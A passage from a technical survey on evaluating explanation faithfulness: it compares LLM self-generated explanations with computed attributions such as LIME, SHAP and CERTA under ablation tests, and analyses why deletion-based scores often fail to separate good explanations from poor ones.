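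| Word redacted | Tulu 2 7B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Found by redacting each word | 34.2% | 30.4% |

The computed word scores higher almost by construction, as word omission does at K = 1. Its rate is still useful for comparison because it is about the highest any single word could reach. The models' own choices achieved between a third and a half of that rate.

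Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 examples of the computed words. On new texts, the success rate of the models' own choices rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead made almost no difference. The improvement carried over to explanations of more than one word, but on news topics the smaller model's rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. Most of the original gap on sentiment therefore came from something the models could learn. A self-explanation from a model trained this way approximates a computed attribution using less compute, so we should expect the two to score alike.

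### Matching records

The largest comparison, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether two camera listings refer to the same camera model. Each language model scored the features of the two records, either as whole fields (such as the title or the price) or as single words.

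They removed the top 10, 20, 33, 50, 70 and 90% of features and recorded the model's F1 score, which falls when the model misses matches or reports false ones. The final score is the area under the F1 curve. Lower is better, because removing the right features should make the model fail quickly.

The computed methods were LEMON, a version of LIME for record matching, and CERTA. CERTA copies values from other records into one of the two records being compared and counts the changes that flip the answer. The table shows averages over the ten datasets, first for fields and then for words.

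| Explanation | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated, plain prompt | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Self-generated, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| Self-generated, ten worked examples | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| LEMON | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| CERTA | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

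Every difference between self-generated and computed explanations was statistically significant across the datasets after correction for multiple comparisons. The averages also don't depend on a few extreme datasets. For whole fields, the worked-examples prompt gave the best self-generated explanations for all three models, but LEMON still beat them on 26 of 30 model-dataset combinations, tied on one and lost narrowly on three.

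Teofili and colleagues say that the computed methods stayed below 0.1 across datasets, but this is true only of the averages. On an artificial dataset with 105 fields in each record, LEMON scored between 0.19 and 0.35 for whole fields. The self-generated explanations did worse there too, at 0.39 to 0.78.

The design has two weaknesses. It has no random baseline, so we can't tell how far above chance the self-generated explanations scored. It also uses F1, which compares the model's answers with the true labels instead of with its original answers. A model that always outputs "no match" has an F1 score of zero, so the test mainly measures how quickly removing features stops the model from recognising matches. We learn little from it about why the model rejected a pair.

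Neither weakness explains why computed attributions scored so much better, since the test removed the same share of features and used the same measure for both kinds of explanation. CERTA probably leads partly because its method resembles the test. It picks features whose changes flip answers, and the test gives higher scores for flips from "match" to "no match".

The task probably helped too. On one dataset of product listings with only three fields per record, CERTA's score for ChatGPT-5 was 0.00. F1 must therefore have collapsed at the first step, when the researchers removed the top 10% of features, which can hardly have been more than one field. When so much depends on one feature out of a few, ranking it second instead of first worsens the score much more than the same mistake would in a film review with several words of praise.

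### Right features in the wrong order?

A further experiment by Teofili and colleagues suggests what was wrong with the self-generated explanations. They collected the features that a model ranked highest under each of the three prompts and kept the half of the fields, or the five words, that appeared most often. Then they ran LEMON or CERTA on these features alone, adding more if the first selection had too little influence. The average scores were at most 0.03 worse than those of the full computed methods and far better than those of the self-generated explanations.

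So the models usually listed the important features near the top, and their errors were mostly in the order. This doesn't prove that the models could identify the features they were using, because the shortlist covered half of the fields and the procedure could extend it. A person who understood the task could probably produce a similar shortlist.

Each model's ranking of the fields also changed with the prompt. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement across prompts was 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. Average agreement between a model's ranking of whole fields and a ranking built from its scores for the words in those fields never exceeded 0.09. Rankings this inconsistent can't all accurately describe what the model's answer depends on, unless the prompts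 themselves changed how it reached the answer.

*Mind the Gap* found that guessing and checking also works for counterfactual explanations, in which the model rewrites the input to change its own answer. The rewritten inputs often looked sensible but did not always change the answer. Generating several varied rewrites and keeping only those that changed the answer solved this problem, and was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

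### Is the test unfair to self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that existing faithfulness tests aren't suitable for self-explanations. If that is right, the losses above may be only weak evidence against self-explanations.

Its first objection is that answers and explanations vary between runs, so a single result isn't conclusive. To address this, Teofili and colleagues ran every experiment five times on the models' least random setting. The results varied by less than 5%, while the self-generated explanations often scored at least twice as high as LEMON's.

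The paper also objects that models are sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt, such as a missing comma, and that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. ChatGPT's accuracy on the film reviews supports the second point, as it was 92% when ChatGPT only classified the sentences and between 80% and 88% when it also had to explain itself. An explanation obtained with one prompt may therefore not apply to answers obtained with another. Using the same prompt throughout avoids this problem, and the researchers did so when they compared ChatGPT's word scores with LIME. Sensitivity to trivial changes affects every explanation method that deletes text, and matched random deletions can measure the effect.

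The most serious objection is that a language model may ignore the text and rely on what it already knows. For example, it may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is gone. Fayyaz and colleagues found an extreme case of this, but they also showed that masking all of the text could detect the problem and that training on the task largely removed it.

All three objections apply equally to LIME when the model under test is a language model. They are reasons to distrust ablation tests on language models in general, but they can't explain why self-generated explanations score lower than computed ones on the same model with the same deletions. Random variation and insensitivity to the text would make both kinds of explanation score badly, which would narrow the gap between them.

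The position paper also accepts that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that credited the answer to the missing words. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the tests are unsuitable. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the missing words had no influence. In the Ned Kelly review, the answer stayed the same because other complaints remained, so "awful" and "worst" may still have contributed to the original answer.

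A better argument that these ablation tests are unfair to self-generated explanations would be that the models always had to choose words or passages from the input. A model that recognised a film and knew its reputation might truthfully give that as the reason for its answer, but there would be no word for the tester to remove. Ablation tests therefore can't credit this kind of explanation, which computed attributions can't provide.

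### Ties, wins and losses

The table sorts the comparisons by how the self-generated explanations scored against computed ones. Madsen and colleagues' experiment is missing because it had no computed attributions.

| Study | Task | Features removed | How the computed method works | Self-generated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* | Film-review sentences | Several values of K, or about 20% of words | Deletes words | Tied overall, behind on comprehensiveness at fixed K |
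| Brandl and Eberle | Film reviews, forced-labour news | As many as people marked | Traces the output back through the network | Tied |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, after training | Sentence pairs, medical biographies | At most as many as people marked | Gradients and attention | Lost on one model, otherwise close |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | News summaries | Up to 20% of the text | Deletes sentences and phrases | Lost, with one tie |
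| Doi and colleagues, before training | Sentiment of short texts | One word | Redacts words | Lost |
| Teofili and colleagues | Record matching | 10% to 90% of features | Masks or replaces fields and words | Lost |

None of these studies found that self-generated explanations reliably scored better than computed ones. The strongest result in their favor was Llama 3's on the medical biographies before training, where its explanations flipped 45% to 46% of labels and the gradient methods flipped 36% to 41%. With about 100 texts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

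The task explains only part of the pattern. Two of the ties come from film reviews, where several words often carry the same sentiment, so different lists can do equally well. But Doi and colleagues found a large gap on sentiment too.

K matters mainly when the lists differ in length, as GPT-3.5's drop from 77% to 41% shows. When the lengths match, self-generated explanations have scored worse than computed ones, whether K was a single word, 20% of the text, or a range of up to 90%.

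Self-generated explanations from better models seem to score closer to computed ones, but still worse. DeepSeek-V3 came closer to the computed methods than the much smaller Granite did, and ChatGPT-5's average scores on record matching were better than Llama's under every prompt. But both ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored much worse than LEMON and CERTA.

How closely a computed method resembles the test best predicts how self-generated explanations score against it. They lose most clearly to methods that remove or replace features and record what happens to the output. Against methods that use gradients or trace the output backwards, the results have mostly been ties or small gaps. ChatGPT is the exception, since its explanations scored about the same as LIME and word omission, which both delete words. But its stated confidence was so coarse that neither method had much to measure.

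The studies can't show whether methods that alter the input score higher because they are better at finding what the output depends on, or only because they are better at predicting the effects of that particular kind of alteration. One way to find out would be to compute the attributions by deleting words and then test them by substituting other text. If the self-generated explanations then scored about as well as the computed ones, the computed methods' advantage would have come mostly from their resemblance to the original test.

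## Why do ablation scores fail to separate explanations?

Removing the word that a correct attribution ranks first can give the same score as removing a random word. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 (positive) if a review contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0 (negative) otherwise. If a ten-word review contains both words, a correct attribution ranks them first and second, in either order. Removing only the top-ranked word leaves the output at 1, and so does removing any other single word.

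With K = 1, the tester deletes "excellent". The review still contains "superb", so the output stays at 1 and comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for a random word. With K = 2, the correct attribution gets the full score of 1, while a random pair has only a 1 in 45 chance of doing so.

The reverse happens if two words matter only together. Suppose a second classifier outputs 1 only if the review contains both "not" and "bad". Deleting either word changes the answer, so a list that pairs "not" with "film" gets full comprehensiveness, just as the correct pair does. In total, 17 of the 45 possible pairs get that score.

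The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for both classifiers.

| Words chosen | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant word | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| One irrelevant word | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Both relevant words | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Two irrelevant words | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

When two explanations tie on comprehensiveness, sufficiency separates them, and vice versa, so the easiest fix is to report both. This works less well on real models, which mix the two kinds of evidence. One explanation can then score better on comprehensiveness and the other on sufficiency.

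### Repeated evidence

Ordinary text often repeats its evidence. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." The text is still obviously positive after "great" is masked.

They fix this by recomputing the attributions during the test. They mask the top 10% of words in every text, retrain the model, compute new attributions on the masked texts, and then mask the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the model has to use "liked", so a faithful method should now rank "liked" first. They tried this on medical records averaging about 2,200 tokens, which contain many redundancies. When the task was to predict diabetes, gradient attributions beat random masking only with the recomputation.

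When the attribution is recomputed after each removal, the score measures a series of attributions rather than the one the user saw. If the user saw a list with only "great", a good score shows that the method would have found "liked" eventually, but that list was still incomplete. Removing 10% of the words at a time can also leave some redundant words in place. Removing one word at a time would avoid this, but would require retraining the model for every word. A tester could keep the original model and recompute only the attribution, but would have to run LIME again after each removal.

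Redundancy is also hard to diagnose from the scores. *MCIR* (2026) compares deletion curves for four attribution methods and finds that the curves converge as more variables are removed. The remaining variables may be compensating for correlated ones that were removed, but the curves alone can't show whether this is the cause.

### Words that matter only together

Edin and colleagues use a toy model that outputs 0.7 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. Removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives cumulative drops of 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.85. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 gives 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.925, the highest possible. To get the best score, an attribution has to rank a feature from the 0.3 pair above one from the 0.7 pair, so a search for the highest-scoring ranking would find a misleading one.

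Other deletion tests have the same difficulty as top-K tests. In the "not bad" classifier, deleting "not" lowers the output by 1, deleting "bad" lowers it by 1, and deleting both also lowers it by 1. To predict all three results, the scores for the two words would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1. Whatever two scores we choose, the errors on the three deletions total at least 1.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) conjectures that this minimum error grows exponentially with the number of features that must all be present. If so, no list of single-feature scores could satisfy every deletion test on a model with many such features. The paper proposes a network that attributes its output to groups of features. This helps people building a new model, but someone testing an existing classifier would have to search for the groups, and ten words form 1,013 groups of two or more.

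### How many words to remove

Changing K can reverse the ranking of two attributions. Suppose removing both "excellent" and "superb" from a review lowers a predicted probability by 0.40, removing only one of them has no effect, and removing "charming" separately lowers it by 0.15. Attribution A ranks "excellent" first, then "superb" and "charming", while attribution B ranks "charming" first, then "excellent" and "film". Removing the top word lowers the probability by 0 for A and 0.15 for B, but removing the top two lowers it by 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B.

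| K | Comprehensiveness of A | Comprehensiveness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

B wins at K = 1 and loses at the two larger values. A wins on the average over all three, 0.32 to 0.15, but the average hides that B's first choice was better for anyone who reads only the top word.

Comparing lists of different lengths is worse, because removing more words usually changes the output more, whatever the words are. In the "excellent or superb" review, K random words include both relevant words with probability K(K − 1) ÷ 90, which is 22% for five words and 62% for eight. Eight random words would therefore score 0.62 on average, while a list containing only "excellent" would score 0.

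The tester should therefore remove the same number of words for every explanation, including the random ones. But a fixed length forces some explanations to include padding. If an answer depended on one word, a model asked for five has to add four irrelevant ones. Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency penalises this padding much.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find the right list length from the scores themselves. Its test removes a random sample of limited size from the top-ranked features. As the list grows, the score rises until the list includes all the most influential features. Beyond a certain length, the score falls because unimportant features dilute the sample. The turning point therefore indicates how many features matter most. But the proof assumes that the attribution ranks the features correctly, which is what an ablation test is supposed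 to check.

### Damage from the removal itself

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of an accuracy drop comes from lost information and how much from the model's unfamiliarity with damaged inputs. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

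When nearly any removal causes a collapse, good and bad attributions get similar scores. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model before measuring the drop:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times to average out random variation.
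4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The better the attribution, the lower the accuracy should be.

On all three image collections tested, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) did no better than an edge detector or randomly chosen pixels, and usually did worse than random. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. Two other methods, which compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the image and then average their squares or take their variance, did far better than random.

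These results don't prove that the gradient methods are worthless. Zheng and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If an attribution outlines a bird accurately, the removed area is bird-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole, so a good attribution could get a bad score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

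### Why retraining changes the question

A retrained network can use evidence that the original network didn't use. Suppose every positive review in the training set contains both "excellent" and "superb", and the original classifier relies only on "excellent". A correct attribution highlights "excellent". The tester deletes that word from all the reviews and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "superb". Accuracy doesn't drop, so the correct attribution looks no better than a random one.

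Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, the inputs may have been uninformative or redundant. They recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone.

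An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues exposes a deeper difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone, which they take as the correct result.

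But the fitted model did depend on those 12 features. All 16 features share a noise term, and least squares gives weight to the 12 uninformative ones because they help subtract that noise from the other four. Removing them without retraining therefore disrupts the model's calculation, whereas the retrained model cancels the noise using the features that remain. Both tests were correct, the retraining test about which features are informative about the label and the ordinary test about which features this model was using.

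This makes retraining a poor way to tell a model's own attribution from another model's. The test gives high scores to features that predict the label in the data, regardless of which model relies on them. It also scores a method's attributions over a whole dataset, so it can't assess the explanation of a single output.

### Training a model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues reject part of the case for retraining. They argue that a particular trained model's confidence undoubtedly fell because the tester replaced some features. Asking what the model would have done if it had seen such inputs in training, they say, means asking about a different model.

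They still object to off-distribution inputs, for another reason. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model's response to an input unlike any in its training depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a classifier that has learned the sentiment of single words but has never seen the mask token. Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that it gives "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the mask gets 0.50 after one training run and 0.90 after another, the measured importance of "wonderful" is 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, even though both models may have learned the same thing about the word.

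Their solution, counterfactual training, includes incomplete texts in the training data from the start. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement rules.

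Counterfactual training changed the ablation scores a great deal. One method in the study searched through random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 model runs, and kept the set with the best score. On sentence pairs, its average sufficiency on ordinary models was −1.5 points, which means the models were more confident on average about the chosen fragment than about the whole text. LIME's sufficiency was 20.0. After counterfactual training, the search scored 15.4 and LIME scored 27.1. Much of the search's near-perfect score had come from fragments that happened to make models without this training more confident.

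But more meaningful scores don't necessarily separate explanations better. LIME's lead over integrated gradients on comprehensiveness shrank on all five datasets in the main results. It fell from 48 points to 32 on sentence pairs, and from 16 to 8 on a fact-checking dataset. Part of the original lead may have come from LIME finding words whose absence disrupted the model.

Counterfactual training is a good solution for developers who will deploy the model they trained this way, but an outside tester has to take the model as it is. For that case, Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, then remove no more during the test than was removed in training. They use the same copy to test every attribution method. The gaps in its training inputs don't depend on any attribution, so they can't leak the class as gaps can in the retraining test.

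Zheng and colleagues checked whether this works by degrading attributions from two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM. They replaced between 0 and 100% of each attribution with noise, in steps of 20%, which gave six explanations with a known order of quality. The table shows how well three tests recovered that order on two image collections by removing the top-ranked pixels. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is an exactly reversed one.

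| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both older tests ranked the Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100 almost backwards, giving the noisiest ones the best scores. But all three tests ranked the explanations correctly in all four columns when they removed the *lowest*-ranked pixels instead. On single sentences from film reviews, ordinary removal also ranked the explanations perfectly, so the repair could not improve the ranking.

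A fine-tuned copy is a different model, so its scores may not reflect faithfulness to the original. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal that used a separate evaluation model. The noise experiment doesn't remove this worry, because adding noise should make an attribution worse for both models. Scores from the copy might rank six very different noise levels correctly and still fail to distinguish the original's own attribution from a good one taken from another model.

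Some models can handle masked tokens themselves, so they need no separate copy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adapts the language model RoBERTa to accept masked tokens, without any loss of performance on 16 datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea applied to a much larger model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Steerling is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

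Even for these models, a top-K test can create unusual inputs. Random masking during training seldom removes every word of praise from a review and leaves everything else, but masking the words a good attribution ranks highest does. A model that fills gaps well may also infer the missing word from its context, so masking "great" before "I really liked it" may remove little information.

### What goes in the gap

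Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules on ordinary models by removing the same random tokens under each and measuring accuracy. Masking tokens and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. Setting word vectors to zero gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than masking. Averaging over words proposed by a language model produces the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best rule. Hase and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the input is more off-distribution. That interpretation is doubtful for the language model's substitutes because they can introduce new evidence. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible", for example, should change the prediction.

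The choice of replacement can also determine which attribution method ranks highest. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier using over 2,000 photographs. They tried several replacements for the removed pixels, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The rankings changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

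They also prove that this happens with a linear model, where nothing is hidden. Suppose the output is 3a + b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero changes the output by 3, and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so b ranks higher. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a ranks higher. Zero replacement favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while added noise favours methods that use the weight alone. Both kinds of method describe the model accurately, but the first measures how much a feature contributes to this output, and the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the feature.

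Rankings were much more stable when Picard and colleagues started with a blank image and restored the top-ranked pixels first. But about 80% of the resulting score came from steps where the image was still very different from the classifier's training images. When they removed pixels from an intact image, 80% of the score came from the early steps, where the image still looked fairly normal. The stable rankings may therefore mainly reflect how quickly each method makes the image resemble the training images again.

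An ideal replacement would remove information without making the image look strange. None of the usual replacements did both, and those that removed information better pushed the image off-distribution faster. Many also weren't neutral, since the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image made up entirely of the replacement. The researchers propose constructing an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer and taking the replacement pixels from it. This improves the trade-off, but it requires access to the network's internals and a different replacement for each model.

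Sometimes the purpose of an explanation determines which baseline to use. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in loan rejection notices. It replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, so the reasons show what separates the applicant from someone the bank would accept. The official commentary on the US rules suggests other benchmarks, such as the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or the average among all applicants. These two benchmarks could produce different reasons for the same rejection, and both explanations could be faithful.

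A film review has no obvious reference text, so the best a tester can do is try several replacement rules and report each result. In *ICE*, changing the rule moved one attention attribution's win rate by 44 points. If the winner changes with the rule, averaging the results won't show which explanation is more faithful in general.

### Outputs that barely respond

For some outputs, the test can't separate explanations. The first toy classifier labels a review negative if it contains neither "excellent" nor "superb", and no deletion can change that label. Every explanation of a negative review therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0, so all explanations would tie on half of a balanced dataset.

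Real classifiers can be lopsided in the same way. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tested five attribution methods on four datasets and found that the effect of removing features can vary substantially between classes. The replacement strategies with the strongest average effects were often the most uneven across classes. A tester who picks the strategy that causes the largest drops may therefore pick the most biased one.

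Reporting scores separately for each class reveals the problem. The paper also recommends trying replacements that push the model towards different classes, such as substituting praise in a negative review. But the output might then change because the model is sensitive to the new word, not because it relied on the old one. Scores may also differ between classes because the method really does explain one class better than another. To test for this, Baer et al. (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use artificial data. They know where the relevant features are, so they can check whether the attributions themselves are worse for one class.

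Very confident models cause a similar problem. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are 10, which is a probability of 0.99995. Removing half of that evidence lowers the log-odds to 5, but the probability is still 0.993, so comprehensiveness is only 0.007. Measuring the change in log-odds would reveal the effect, but it also gives large scores to changes that make no practical difference to the answer.

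If a model returns only labels, the tester can switch on random sampling, ask for the answer many times and measure the proportion of answers that are "positive". With 100 runs, the standard error of this proportion is at most 0.05, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.92 to 0.55, but not from 0.92 to 0.88. Testing two explanations at five values of K would take 1,000 runs for each review, plus 100 for the unaltered text.

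### A flat score of 0.62

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, August 2026) appears to show an ablation test that can't separate explanations. The researchers trained several models to predict levels of malnutrition in Madagascar, using 253 records with 83 features. For one of them, XGBoost (a widely used method that combines many decision trees), the fidelity score was about 0.62 whether they removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and it was nearly identical for SHAP and LIME.

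The result depends on how they define fidelity, a word that Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, list among the terms that lack a standard definition. The formula in the audit is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top K)| ÷ |f(x)|

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 therefore means that removing the top features hardly changed the output. Ralinirina and colleagues describe it the other way round, as a sign that the removal noticeably shifted the prediction.

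By the formula, a score of 0.62 means that the output changed by an average of 38%. If removing 3 features changes the output as much as removing 82, SHAP and LIME may both have put every feature that mattered in their top three, which would be a success for both methods. Ralinirina and colleagues instead attribute this to the model being so confident that any removal would have changed its output by a similar amount.

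The audit has no random baseline, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. If removing three random features also changed the output by 38%, the test was insensitive, and if it hardly changed the output, both attributions were good. There is a reason to doubt that both were good. On some records, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so its top three there were arbitrary.

The reversed definition matters more for the neural network in the audit. Removing LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6%. This gave LIME a fidelity of 0.984, which Ralinirina and colleagues take as evidence that those features were important. Removing SHAP's top three changed the output by 16.1%, ten times as much, yet SHAP got the lower fidelity score. The audit averages fidelity with a measure of stability to produce a "Trust Score", so attributions get a higher Trust Score for picking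 features that don't matter.

The proposed remedy for flat scores is to train a less confident model. This barely helped with XGBoost, where the SHAP scores were then 0.715 for 3 features and 0.712 for 82. The remedy also has the same drawback as retraining, because the tester explains a different model.

### Rescaling the scores

The range of scores that an attribution can get depends on the model, and the ranges for two models may not overlap. In Edin and colleagues' model with two pairs of features, both features in a pair are needed, and average comprehensiveness can range from 0.650 to 0.925. If the model is changed so that either feature is enough, the range becomes 0.325 to 0.600. The worst possible ranking for the original model therefore scores higher than the best possible ranking for the changed one.

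Rescaling the scores to a common range makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't break a tie between two explanations of the same output, because both scores are rescaled in the same way. It can still change which explanation has the higher average over many texts, since it gives more weight to texts with a narrow attainable range. On a text where the best and worst rankings score only 0.01 apart, rescaling could turn a trivial difference between explanations into a large one.

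Finding the limits can also take a lot of computation, since even ten words have about 3.6 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search. Keeping five partial rankings at each step was enough on most of their datasets, but they needed 1,000 for news stories with a median length of 37 words, which could take more than a million model runs for a single story.

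### Removing words by degrees

Zhao and Aletras propose a graded removal that doesn't require the tester to choose K. In their version of comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its vector on average, and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%, so two redundant words can be partly removed at the same time.

This changed which attributions ranked highest. DeepLift, a gradient-based method, beat random explanations in 56.1% of comparisons under graded comprehensiveness, the highest rate of the five methods. Under the ordinary version, its rate was 37.2%, the second lowest. Graded removal may not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, though, because a vector with half its entries missing doesn't correspond to any word.

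Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify another problem in a version of graded removal that keeps or blanks whole words at random. Each word's score is its chance of being kept in the sufficiency test. If method A's scores average 0.1 over a ten-word review, the model receives about one word. If method B ranks the words identically but its scores average 0.5, the model receives about five. As with lists of unequal length, B will usually get a better sufficiency score because more words are kept, even though it reveals nothing more about the model.

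They fix this by raising all the scores to a power, chosen so that the average reaches a set target. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.22, while their square roots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, average 0.4. They repeat the test at many targets and compare the resulting curves. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, scored well on the corrected version of comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

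The correction keeps the order of the words but changes their relative weights. In the example, the first word's score goes from four times the second's to twice the second's. Graded removal was supposed to test whether an attribution gets these proportions right, but after the correction it no longer tests the proportions the attribution originally assigned.

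## What does a weak or undistinguished score say about LIME?

A low ablation score is only weak evidence against LIME, because the two measure different things. LIME estimates how much a word matters on average when many other words are missing, while a top-K test measures the effect of deleting a few chosen words from the full text. The two results can disagree even when both are correct. A low score can also come from real faults in a LIME explanation, most of which are easy to check for.

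### What LIME computes

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to describe how a model behaves on inputs close to the one the user asks about. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the standard version for text. For a text with d different words, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick s of the different words at random and delete every occurrence of each. In "This film has a wonderful cast and a moving story", both copies of "a" go or stay together.
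3. Run the model on the remaining text and record the probability of the class.
4. Give this sample a weight that is higher the closer it is to the original text.
5. After 5,000 samples, fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present.

The weight in step 4 is

weight = exp[−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² ÷ (2ν²)]

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. In a text of ten different words, a sample with one word missing has a weight of 0.98. With five words missing the weight is 0.50, and with nine it is 0.02.

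The fit in step 5 is a weighted ridge regression, which chooses β to minimise

[sum over samples of weight × (y − β·z)²] + λ‖β‖²

Here y is the recorded probability, and z is a list of ones and zeros showing which words are present. The entries of β are the scores LIME reports, and β·z is the formula's prediction, a constant plus the scores of the words that remain. The last term discourages large scores, but with 5,000 samples, a few dozen words and λ = 1, it has little effect.

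*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) points out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice, whereas Kernel SHAP derives its weights from game theory. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score when ν is about 0.1 and a positive score when ν is above 0.2.

For long texts and a wide bandwidth, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give a simple formula for the score LIME approaches as the number of samples grows:

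score of a word ≈ 3 × (average output when that word is kept − the mean of this average over all words)

A word therefore scores highly if the output tends to be higher when LIME doesn't delete that word. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0.

### Why a correct answer can score zero

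For a text of 100 different words, LIME's samples delete about 50 words on average, or about 30 when the samples are weighted. A test with K = 5 deletes five. LIME's 5,000 samples almost certainly don't include the shortened text that the test uses.

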